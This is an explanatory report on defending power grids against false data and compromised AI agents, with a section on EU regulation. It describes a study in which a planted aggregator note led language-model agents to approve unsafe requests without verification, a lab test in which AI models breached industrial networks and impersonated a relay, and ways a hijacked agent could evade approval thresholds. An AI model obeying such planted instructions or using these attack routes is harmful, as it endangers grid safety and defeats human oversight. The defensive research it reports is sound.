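In the main test, the attacker controls all the data from the solar systems and knows the operator's model and measurements, but cannot alter the operator's own sensors or the smart meters. Almost nothing else on the network measures what the solar systems report, so the estimate follows their data closely, and the attacker can shift it with very little effect on the residuals. In the median case, the largest change to any reported voltage was only 0.53%.

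Without the attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests, but under attack it approved 95% of them (95% confidence interval 90 to 97%). This gate already included a test for bad data. A version without that test, comparable to TwinGridShield but able to calculate voltage, approved all 147.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
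|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar systems for new readings and compares them with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Compares smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the result from smart meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculates the result and tries a small step first | 3.1% | 22% |

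Safety margins gave little protection, because an attacker who knew the margin could aim just beyond it. New readings from the solar systems were almost useless, because the attacker falsified those too. A data-space connector would not have helped either, because it verifies who sent the data, not whether the data are true.

### How the independent gate works

The best gate in the table starts with the ordinary checks. If the request passes, the gate reads four smart meters at the points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and approves the request only if

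measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

at all four points. It then applies a quarter or half of the requested change and checks whether the voltage responds as predicted.

Suppose the true voltage at one house is 103.9% of normal and the request would raise it by 1.3 points, to 105.2%. The attacker makes the estimate show 103.4%, so the ordinary gate predicts 104.7% and approves. An accurate smart meter shows 103.9%, so the independent gate rejects the request.

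Comparing the meter reading with the estimate is a weaker test. Smart meters in the simulation typically had a fixed error of about 0.3%, so a difference of half a percentage point between the two could be an ordinary inaccuracy. The attacker could exploit that uncertainty to avoid detection by falsifying the voltage at only a few locations.

Meter errors also explain the gate's own mistakes. If the meter in the example read 0.3 points low, the gate would calculate 104.9% at that house and have to rely on the other three meters. If a meter reads high, the gate may reject a safe request. Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen reduced the share of unsafe requests the gate approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised false rejections from 11% to 37%.

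The gate rejected 22% of safe requests, but every safe request in the study would have ended within 1% of the limit. Most of the rejected requests were even closer. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those that would end between 0.75% and 1% away. On an ordinary day, when many requests stay well below the limit, the gate would reject a much smaller share of safe requests.

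Xia therefore suggests using the smart-meter check only for requests that the twin predicts will end near the limit. That could reopen the gap, because the attacker falsifies that prediction. The figure for the gate with a 1% margin implies that the attacker could make 22% of the unsafe requests appear at least 1% below the limit. If the cut-off were 1% below the limit, those requests would never reach the smart-meter check.

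### Why not add the smart meters to the estimate?

A grid operator might prefer to feed the smart-meter readings into state estimation, so that the whole control room benefits. Xia compared the two methods using the same four meters and adjusted both gates to reject about the same number of safe requests. Recalculating the result let through 8.4% of unsafe requests (95% interval 6.0 to 10.9%), while feeding the readings into state estimation let through 31.9% (24.8 to 39.0%).

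State estimation fits a single estimate to all its readings, so false data from 26 solar systems outweighed correct readings from four meters that appeared about as accurate. The four meters typically removed only 16% of the false shift. In the example above, the estimate would move from 103.4% to about 103.5%, and the gate would still approve the request. If the gate instead recalculates the result directly, one correct reading is enough to block the request.

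The estimate did nearly as well once Xia set the software to give much less weight to everything the solar systems reported. It then approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, which is not clearly different from 8.4%. When the attacker controlled only the data of the systems making the request, this version did better than the recalculation by 8.1 percentage points, because the other solar systems still supplied untampered data. However, someone has to decide in advance which source to distrust.

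People can also give independent information too little weight. According to UCTE, in November 2006 RWE told E.ON Netz by phone what RWE's relay settings were, at least 18 minutes before the line between them failed. E.ON's control-room operators still issued the command that made the line fail.

### Attacks designed for the new gate

The attacks described so far targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate's rules, but not of the smart-meter readings. This test used 300 new requests, 143 of them unsafe.

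This revealed a serious flaw in the twin, which used a solar system's reported output to calculate how much its output could rise. Suppose a 100 kW system is limited to 20 kW and sends a request to lift the limit. Its output could rise by 80 kW, but if the attacker reports that the system already produces 90 kW, the twin predicts a rise of only 10 kW. The gate would then add this small rise to an accurate smart-meter reading and approve the request. Attacks that used this flaw got 87% of unsafe requests approved.

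The repair makes the twin start from the limit that the grid operator set, 20 kW in this example, and ignore the reported output. After the repair, attacks designed for the gate succeeded with 20% of unsafe requests. Attacks designed for the ordinary gate succeeded with 11% of the same new requests, which is a fairer comparison than the 3.1% from the earlier test.

Most of the unsafe requests that the gate still approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5%, the gate approved 1.7%. The gate that added smart meters to the estimate approved 43% of those requests and 78% of all unsafe requests.

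The 20% figure might be higher with a more thorough search for attacks, because the attacker chose from only 18 prepared ones for each request. The flaw also shows how hard it is to make evidence fully independent, since one of the gate's inputs still relied on the solar systems' data even though Xia designed the gate specifically to avoid this.

### Wrong records

False data can come from record errors as well as attackers. Local networks carry power on three separate conductors, called phases, and most homes connect to only one. Suppose a solar system is on phase A but the records list it on phase B. The twin then predicts a voltage rise on phase B, and the gate reads meters there while the voltage on phase A rises above the limit.

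Smart meters help less when the grid operator's records list the wrong phases, because the operator uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. The gate then matches correct readings to the wrong phases. With wrong phase labels, the ordinary gate approved 42% of the 98 unsafe requests. Recalculating the result from smart meter readings reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced it to 12%.

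The trial step helps because it compares the prediction with what the grid actually does. It missed some errors because the gate often limited the step to a quarter of the requested change, and the unexpected voltage rise was then too small to distinguish from meter noise. A larger step would reveal more errors, but it might push the voltage over the limit.

| Wrong record or setting | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary gate | Approved by the independent gate with a trial step |
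|---|---|---|
| Solar system recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Electrical resistance of a line understated | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's automatic voltage control switched off | 12% | 3% |
| Position of a voltage regulator misreported | 14% | 1% |
| Switch positions out of date | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary bad-data test caught the outdated switch positions because they changed the flows so much. But the gate then also rejected every safe request, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

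Errors of this kind are common in Europe. *Smart Meters Phase Identification for Topology Verification*, a Belgian case study by Théate, Duchesne and colleagues, reports that many distribution operators lack complete and accurate information about their networks. *A Data-Driven Approach for Topology Correction in Low Voltage Networks with DERs* (2025), written partly by staff of the Dutch operator Alliander, describes how to use smart-meter voltages to find outdated and missing records. Correcting phase labels before giving an agent any authority would remove the error that the independent gate handled worst.

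AI agents can also produce false data when every meter is correct. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated one agent that forecasts, one that estimates the network's state and one that sends commands. Their checker compares the agents' messages with measurements and a model of the grid. It mostly missed messages that were out of date but consistent with each other.

Bahi and Masrur planted 257 errors in the forecasts and estimates. Only three led to an unsafe command, but an attacker could look for those few.

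### Do AI agents check for themselves?

Xia also used the language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as the agent. Each could run the state estimation and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and apply a trial step. Each model then approved the request, approved part of it, rejected it or passed it to a person. The tools labelled the source of each piece of data, but the agents in the basic test had no instructions to verify anything.

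In 174 decisions on unsafe requests under attack, the agents caused no violation of the voltage limit, while a simple program that trusted the false estimate approved every one of these requests. Xia had expected the agents to fail like the ordinary gate, since they saw the same estimate, but they read smart meters in 89 to 100% of sessions and noticed when the readings were higher than the estimate.

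Xia gives 2.1% as the upper end of the 95% interval, assuming that the 174 decisions are independent. But they came from only 29 different requests, each used with three models and two attacks. If the models tend to succeed or fail on the same requests, the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

The agents' habit of checking was easy to disturb. In another test, a note from the aggregator stated that verification was not required.

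| Violations of the voltage limit | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False solar data, no note | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| False solar data with the planted note | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Wrong phase labels | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Wrong phase labels, with checking rules in the prompt | 1 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

After the note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet read 12 meters before its wrong approval, but all of them were at the solar systems making the request, and the twin predicted the largest rise elsewhere. The counts are too small to rank the models or tell whether writing the rules into the prompt helped or hurt.

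Xia then applied the independent gate to the decisions that the agents had made when their prompts contained no checking rules. The gate removed seven of the eight violations and added none, a result that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016). The remaining violation involved a wrong phase label.

The agents were cautious even when requests were safe and the data correct. They released only 68 to 76% of the power requested, mostly because they approved some requests only in part. The simple program combined with the independent gate released 96%.

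### Does it help to make the check mandatory?

In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In one version, they could ignore it. In the other, the grid accepted a command only if the gate had approved exactly that command.

| Model | Violations when the check was voluntary | Violations when it was mandatory | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 | 0.73 |
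| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 | 0.25 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations, and the small increases could easily be due to chance. The agents already used the check in nearly every session, so the requirement changed little. All but one of their violations came from commands the check had approved. The exception was a trial step that exceeded the limit by 0.01%. Almost all of the others involved wrong phase labels.

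Making the safety gate mandatory matters much more when an agent does not cooperate, and a hijacked agent might not. Xia also ran a program that never used the gate. It caused 72 violations when the gate was voluntary, including all 52 unsafe requests under attack, but none when the gate was mandatory, because the grid then carried out none of its commands.

### Would it work on a real network?

The study has one author, and nobody has published a replication. All its results come from simulations of one American test network at single moments in time. All the requests near the voltage limit arose in the same part of that network, which has half of the solar capacity. A European network with different equipment and more or fewer sensors could give quite different percentages. The reason the ordinary gate failed is more general, because it follows from the mathematics that Liu and colleagues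 published in 2009.

The language-model results are even narrower, covering one family of models, small numbers of requests, and tools that Xia designed to make independent evidence easy to find. The attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks. An agent in an older control room might have no smart-meter tool, or no label showing that two readings came from the same cloud service.

Delay is another practical problem, because reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes and the trial step adds more. That is acceptable when a solar farm's operator wants to export more power, but it would use up much of the time available to relieve an overloaded line.

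The most important assumption is that the smart meter readings have not been falsified. In many European countries the distribution operator runs the meters as well as the network, so an intruder who got into its systems might reach both. An aggregator might also receive solar data and meter data through the same platform, so one stolen credential could expose both.

Xia did not test an attacker who controls some of the smart meters. The gate rejects a request if any of its four readings leads to a result above the limit, so the attacker would have to falsify every reading that would otherwise reveal the danger. That would be difficult for someone who had broken into a few meters, but easy for someone who controlled the system that collects all the readings.

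## Which safeguards still work once the agent is compromised?

If an attacker controls an AI agent, the safeguards most likely to hold are those the agent cannot change, such as a limit built into a battery or a protection relay that engineers can set only on site. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, but an attacker can still misuse the commands the agent is allowed to use. Human approval is less reliable than it sounds. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when an AI suggestion was wrong. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards against a hostile agent on grid equipment, so much of the case for them rests on engineering judgement.

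Suppose an aggregator's agent controls 100,000 home batteries. Each can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW, so together they can draw or supply up to 500 MW. An attacker has taken over the agent completely and has found commands that pass the safety gate, perhaps by falsifying the readings the gate relies on. How much damage the attacker can do now depends on the other safeguards.

### Separate identities and minimal permissions

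An agent with its own digital identity can use only the permissions attached to that identity. The battery agent needs only to read charge levels and set charging power, so the systems that update the batteries' software or create accounts should reject its requests.

In their May 2026 guidance on agentic AI, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend that systems check permissions at every request. If a system checks only when the agent starts, an attacker can keep using a permission that the company has since withdrawn.

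Permissions tend to grow over time. The agencies give the fictional example of a company that grants a purchasing agent broad access to avoid delays and never reviews it. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

The aggregator could divide its fleet among ten agents with separate keys, so that a stolen key would give control of only 50 MW. But one planted instruction might compromise all ten if they run the same model and read the same vendor bulletins. Even the narrowest permissions let an attacker charge the batteries at the worst possible moment, because charging batteries is the agent's job. The main drawback is that someone has to keep many narrow permissions up to date, and work stops when one is missing.

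### Read access without write access

A company can separate the agent that reads outside text from the agent that sends commands. ASD's ACSC suggests distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the battery example, the reader would read e-mails and bulletins, then pass a request in a fixed format to the actuator, which would never see the original text. A hidden instruction to change every battery's password would not reach the actuator, because the format has no field for it. A harmful request that fits the format, such as charging at full power at 6 p.m., could still get through.

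An agent with no write access can only advise, but it can still mislead the person it advises, and an intruder can use it to find out where the grid is weak. Withholding write access adds little work if the agent suggests only a few switching actions a day, since a control-room operator can enter the commands, but nobody could enter commands by hand for 100,000 batteries.

### Network zones and one-way links

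Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, a company divides its network into zones and restricts the connections between them. An agent in the office zone should then be able to reach operational technology (OT) only through connections that the company has deliberately allowed.

A one-way link is stricter because its hardware has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. Measurements can leave the control network, but nothing can come back through the link, even if an attacker has stolen a password. CISA and ASD's ACSC, in their joint principles of December 2025, prefer designs in which operational technology pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the network. Because the agent cannot send commands through a one-way link either, this safeguard suits an agent that only gives advice, not one that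 runs batteries.

Attackers may find another route, as they did through the private mobile network in Poland. A laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, published in October 2026, shows how quickly AI can find one. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, in separate network zones. The testers told the AI models where the network boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight attack goals, and in one run they went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

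According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), firewalls and network zones slowed the AI models and blocked some of their actions, but the models often got around them. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, so a better-configured network might have resisted them for longer. A compromised grid agent could be harder to contain, because it might already have a permitted connection into the control zone.

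### Limits inside the devices

Suppose each battery's firmware, the software stored in the device itself, limits remotely commanded changes to 2% of capacity a minute. In t minutes, the fleet's power can then change by at most

ΔP = 0.02 × 500 MW × t

which is 10 MW a minute. Five minutes of hostile control would move at most 50 MW, less than 2% of the 3 GW loss that continental Europe plans for. A neighbourhood with 200 of the batteries would see a change of only 100 kW. The limit would also stop an attacker from switching the fleet rapidly back and forth to make power swings larger, since the output could change by only about 0.4 MW in 2.5 seconds.

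Without the limit, a battery fleet discharging at full power could switch to charging at full power within seconds, a change of 1,000 MW. Three such fleets could create an imbalance of 3,000 MW.

If the agent can also update the firmware, the attacker can send an update that removes the limit, makes all the batteries wait until the same set time, and then shifts the full 1,000 MW. The batteries should therefore reject any update without a valid signature, and the agent should have no access to the signing key. A gradual rollout would also help. If the update server installs new firmware on only 1% of the batteries on the first day, a malicious update could shift no more than 10 MW that day. But urgent security fixes would also arrive more slowly.

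Even with secure firmware, the limit has gaps:

- It slows a change without capping it. An idle fleet would reach full power after 50 minutes, and the attacker could empty the batteries before the evening peak. A minimum charge that each battery always keeps would limit this.
- It may not cover reactive power. By the same calculation as for hijacked inverters, a fleet running at 500 MW with a power factor of 0.95 could shift it by about 330 MVAr.
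- It could prevent the batteries from supplying fast reserves. Containment reserves have to respond in full within 30 seconds, and at 2% a minute the fleet would deliver only 5 MW in that time. The limit should therefore apply to remote commands but not to the batteries' automatic response to frequency. The settings of that response would then need protection as well, because an attacker who reversed them could make the batteries charge when the frequency fell.

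Booz Allen's test offers a little evidence that local limits can stop an AI attacker. In one run, a local control setting blocked a remote motor start. In another case, a controller at first rejected a command to stop.

### Protection relays the agent cannot alter

A relay that accepts new settings only from an engineer standing in front of it will keep working whatever the agent does. It can still send measurements and fault records to the control room. An attacker who controls the agent may still cause a blackout but will find it much harder to destroy a transformer.

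Remote access to the relay weakens this protection even if the agent isn't permitted to use that access. The attackers in Poland disabled some relays by deleting files. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model found a relay that kept sending an unanswered network request. It worked out how to impersonate the device the request was meant for, which could have let it take control of the relay under the right conditions.

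If relay settings could only be changed on site, a grid operator with relays in hundreds of substations would have to send engineers out whenever new solar farms changed power flows enough to require different settings.

### Revocation of access

If someone notices the attack, the company can cancel the agent's credentials. ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when a task is finished, and automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. In the battery example, suppose staff need ten minutes to notice the attack and the agent's current credential works for another five. With the firmware limit, the attacker could move up to 150 MW in those 15 minutes. Without it, the attacker would finish before anyone noticed.

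Cancelling a credential may not end connections that are already open. The SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's mock factory had live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, so an attacker who controlled the gateway could reach them all without logging in again. The batteries may also have stored the evening's charging schedule, which they would follow even after losing contact with the agent. Staff also have to close open connections and cancel stored commands.

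Disconnection can itself cause harm. If all the batteries were discharging at full power and stopped the moment they lost contact, the grid would suddenly lose 500 MW. It would be safer for them to reduce their output gradually while still responding to the grid's frequency.

### Manual operation and rehearsed restoration

Once the agent is off, something else has to do its work. CISA and ASD's ACSC want companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poor an AI system's results must be before they switch. An aggregator couldn't manage 100,000 batteries by hand, but it could use an ordinary scheduling program or a fixed timetable. Control-room staff could relieve an overloaded line themselves if they still knew how.

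The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that staff regularly practise without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This takes staff time, and the company has to maintain a second set of tools that it rarely uses.

Staff also need clean copies of the agent's software and memory, because a backup made after the attack began might restore the planted instruction. ASD's ACSC advises keeping earlier versions and denying agents write access to logs. Logs the agent cannot alter would help staff work out when the compromise began. The failed restarts in Spain and Portugal show that a written plan for full restoration after a blackout is not enough. Staff need to rehearse it with real power stations and phones.

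### How much can human approval catch?

Human approval works only when there is time for it. A person can spend an hour examining tomorrow's battery schedule, but has much less time after an unexpected failure. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) observed operators at TenneT and designed a procedure for such failures, described in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*. The operator looks at existing plans, limits the AI's search to one region and less than five minutes of calculation, then compares the results and picks a plan. The final stage of the cascade in the 2025 Spanish blackout left only seconds, which is too short for this procedure.

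The approver also needs to see what a command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents that handle computer files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. The reports do not show how often approval prevented harm. The effects of grid commands can be just as hard to see. For example, "Set group 7 to −5 kW" might look routine even if it would overload a line.

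A better display would show the expected flows and voltages before and after the command. Software outside the agent would have to produce it, because a compromised agent could describe a dangerous action as harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, as well as others designed to tire reviewers out.

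Reviewer fatigue is a problem even without an attacker. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks for five approvals a day and another that asks for five hundred. It argues that a person who has reached their three-hundredth routine request is likely to approve a malicious one too. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and Perplexity describe this fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argues that people should review only uncertain or high-impact actions.

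Reviewers would give each request more attention if there were fewer of them, but an attacker could try to stay below the threshold for approval. If the aggregator required approval for changes above 20 MW, the agent could send 25 changes of 19 MW each. The rule should therefore count the total change over a period. ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, so that the agent cannot classify its own commands as routine.

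### Do experts notice wrong advice?

People often accept a computer's recommendation even when other information contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

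| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The mammogram experiment does not show how often a control-room operator would approve a bad command. The comparison is not with radiologists working alone, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good suggestions. Operators can also test a proposal in a simulator, while radiologists have no close equivalent for checking a mammogram.

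However, the effect could be worse in a control room. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, whereas a grid agent might give good advice for months before an attacker took it over. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, and that both experts and novices do this.

There is very little direct evidence from grid control. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure workload, trust and performance when operators use AI advice on possible equipment failures, but it was tried on only one pilot participant. TenneT's GridOptions tool shows evidence for and against each option. Koster and colleagues say this reduces excessive reliance on the tool, but their study did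 not test whether operators would notice wrong advice.

A control room could test this with the planted errors described earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that reviewers not benefit from the actions they review. At an aggregator, that would exclude a trader who earns a bonus from the batteries' profits.

### Should people stay in the loop?

Human approval is easiest to justify when operators have minutes or hours to decide and a mistake would be hard to reverse. A person can phone a substation, ask a neighbouring grid operator whether a request is genuine, or refuse an action that breaks no written rule but makes no sense. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that people are ultimately responsible for safety, and argue that taking part in routine decisions keeps operators trained for emergencies.

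Requiring a person to approve every corrective action could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent, because some grid events end before anyone can read the request. Too many requests also leave reviewers with less attention for important decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents can produce work faster than people can review it, and that the review may stop being effective long before any visible failure.

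Grid relays offer a partial model for limiting an agent. People choose the relay settings in advance, and the relays then act alone. Engineers could similarly approve an agent's range of permitted actions without time pressure, and the agent would act within it. Swissgrid's Optimizer, which activates reserves by itself under regular checks, is a step in this direction. This is safe only if devices or separate software enforce the range. A range written into the agent's instructions would offer no protection once an attacker controlled the agent.

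### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 principles deal specifically with OT. They state that large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. The agencies expect LLMs to work mostly in business networks, on data exported from the control network. They also advise companies to:

- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI;
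- require vendors to let the operator switch off AI features;
- record an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines;
- train staff to check AI results against other sensors;
- test AI on separate equipment before connecting it to live systems.

Cyber security agencies in the English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued the May 2026 guidance. It covers agentic AI in ordinary IT and refers OT operators to the December principles for governance advice. It is stricter than those principles in some ways. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to expand their autonomy in stages. For high-stakes actions, they suggest requiring agreement among several agents as well as human approval. Agreement among agents would add little protection if they all shared the same weakness.

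A grid operator that followed both documents would probably let an LLM agent summarise alarms or suggest plans, but not operate circuit breakers. The documents are advisory and do not set legal duties.

### Which recommendations rest on tests?

Neither document reports tests of its recommendations. The May guidance says that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Other evidence supports some of the safeguards more than others.

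| Safeguard | Main support |
|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Engineering judgement, plus simulations such as the Greek study, in which software blocked forbidden tools |
| Network zones | Booz Allen's laboratory test, in which zones slowed AI attackers but often failed to stop them |
| One-way links | The physical design of the hardware |
| Device-level limits | Calculation, and one blocked motor start in Booz Allen's test |
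| Relays with on-site settings | Long experience of relays, but no published test against a hostile agent |
| Revocation | Engineering judgement |
| Human approval | Experiments in other fields, which mostly reveal its weaknesses |
| Manual fallback | Real recoveries, including the restart of the smaller Polish plant from backups |

In July, the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for LLMs and agents in power systems and operational technology that could fill some of these gaps. Users can change one component at a time, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. This could show how much a particular permission adds to the damage from a compromised agent. Users can also make a scenario harder until the agent fails, which could show how much pressure a safeguard withstands.

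The announcement contains no test results, and none appear to be public yet. The department has published a 95% accuracy figure for a tool from another project that detects and locates cyber threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. That figure does not measure whether any safeguard would contain a hostile agent.

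## What does European law require, and where does it leave gaps?

European law places its strictest cybersecurity duties on large energy companies and those that national authorities consider critical. A small aggregator can control hundreds of megawatts of home batteries and fall outside most of these duties, because the main EU cybersecurity law classifies companies by their staff numbers and finances, not by how much power they can switch. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 and will probably not cover an AI agent that schedules home batteries for a small aggregator.

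| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Companies that develop or use AI systems | Risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in electricity supply |
| NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including energy | Security measures and incident reports | October 2024, through national laws |
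| Electricity cybersecurity network code (Regulation 2024/1366) | Companies whose failure could disturb cross-border electricity flows | Risk assessments, security controls and incident reports | June 2024, in stages |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022/2557) | Companies that a member state designates as critical | Protection against sabotage, disasters and other non-cyber threats | Member states had until 17 July 2026 to choose the companies |
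| Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Manufacturers, importers and sellers of connected products | Secure design, updates and reports of attacks | 11 September 2026 for reports, 11 December 2027 for the rest |

### Does a grid agent count as high-risk?

Most of the AI Act's duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. For the power grid, these are mainly systems whose provider intends them as safety components in the supply of electricity. The provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is a company that uses it.

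*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only optimise performance, automate work or assist users do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

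An agent that moves battery charging to cheap hours seems to fall under that exception, because its purpose is to save money. But if it controls enough batteries to black out a town, its failure could endanger people, and the exception would no longer apply. The regulation does not set a megawatt threshold for this.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take a narrower view. According to the law firm summary in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an AI system in this area is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

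- It is a safety component, which the draft takes to mean that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- It serves the management and operation of electricity supply or another listed service.
- A member state has designated the company that uses it as a critical entity.

The third condition alone would exempt most small aggregators. Providers also may not know whether it is met, because a company does not have to tell its suppliers that it is a critical entity. The company can instead ask for a compliant system in its purchasing terms.

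The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, lists as high-risk an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. It lists a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check as not high-risk, though the difference between the two is hard to see. It also excludes demand forecasting, assistants that make recommendations, and a system that forecasts grid imbalances from the high-risk category, even though the Commission accepts that errors in the imbalance forecasts could affect grid stability.

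None of the electricity examples is a system that sends commands to the grid. The closest comparison is road traffic, where an AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk but one that only analyses traffic flow is not. By that reasoning, an agent that disconnects power lines or changes a power station's output is more likely to be high-risk than one that only advises.

According to the AI Act recital reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, safety components protect infrastructure directly but are not necessary for the system to function. An agent that a battery fleet needs in order to run would fit this description poorly, even though its failure could do more harm than the failure of an optional tool.

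An agent that a transmission system operator uses to relieve overloaded lines is fairly likely to count as high-risk, because it prevents physical damage, the control room could work without it, and the operator is likely to be a critical entity. An aggregator's dispatch agent is much less likely to count. Neither classification is certain, because the guidelines are still a draft and came out before the new definition became law.

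According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), human involvement, such as a person approving commands, would not affect whether an agent is high-risk under the draft. A provider also could not avoid the rules by splitting one high-risk agent into several smaller ones, because the draft treats connected agents with a common high-risk purpose as a single system.

Under the draft, a company might face heavier duties for a safety gate than for the agent it checks if the gate used machine learning to predict the result of each command. Such a gate would exist only to prevent harm, so it would fit the definition better than the agent would. A gate that only applied rules written by engineers would probably not count as AI.

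### What a high-risk agent would need

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk agent to identify and reduce the agent's risks throughout its life. The provider must design the agent so that people can understand its output, override it and stop the agent. The Act's cybersecurity article also requires protection against attempts to manipulate the training data, the model or its inputs, which would include prompt injection.

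The provider then declares that the system complies. No outside body has to check this for a grid agent because, according to the Omnibus, third-party assessment of the listed high-risk uses currently covers only biometric systems. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months.

The Omnibus postponed the start of these duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements.

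Language-model agents change often, so they may not keep the exemption for long. But the Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design. The European Commission wants its first operational AI models for the grid by the end of 2027, so some could arrive just before the deadline.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one standard, on quality management, but the cybersecurity standard was still a draft.

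### Security duties for energy companies

NIS2 covers electricity producers, suppliers, grid operators, charging-point operators and aggregators. It generally applies to companies that have at least 50 employees or whose annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Companies must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and plan how to keep operating after an attack. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

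NIS2 covers smaller companies if a disruption of their service could seriously affect public safety or create a systemic risk. National authorities decide which companies meet this test, and a company normally falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it is established. An authority could therefore have to assess an aggregator whose batteries are mostly abroad.

The electricity network code ranks companies by how badly a cyberattack on them could disturb cross-border electricity flows, which is a measure better suited to the grid. Companies above a first threshold are "high-impact" and must apply minimum security controls, while those above a second, higher threshold are "critical-impact" and must also apply advanced controls. Both groups must report certain attacks within four hours of establishing that the attacks are reportable.

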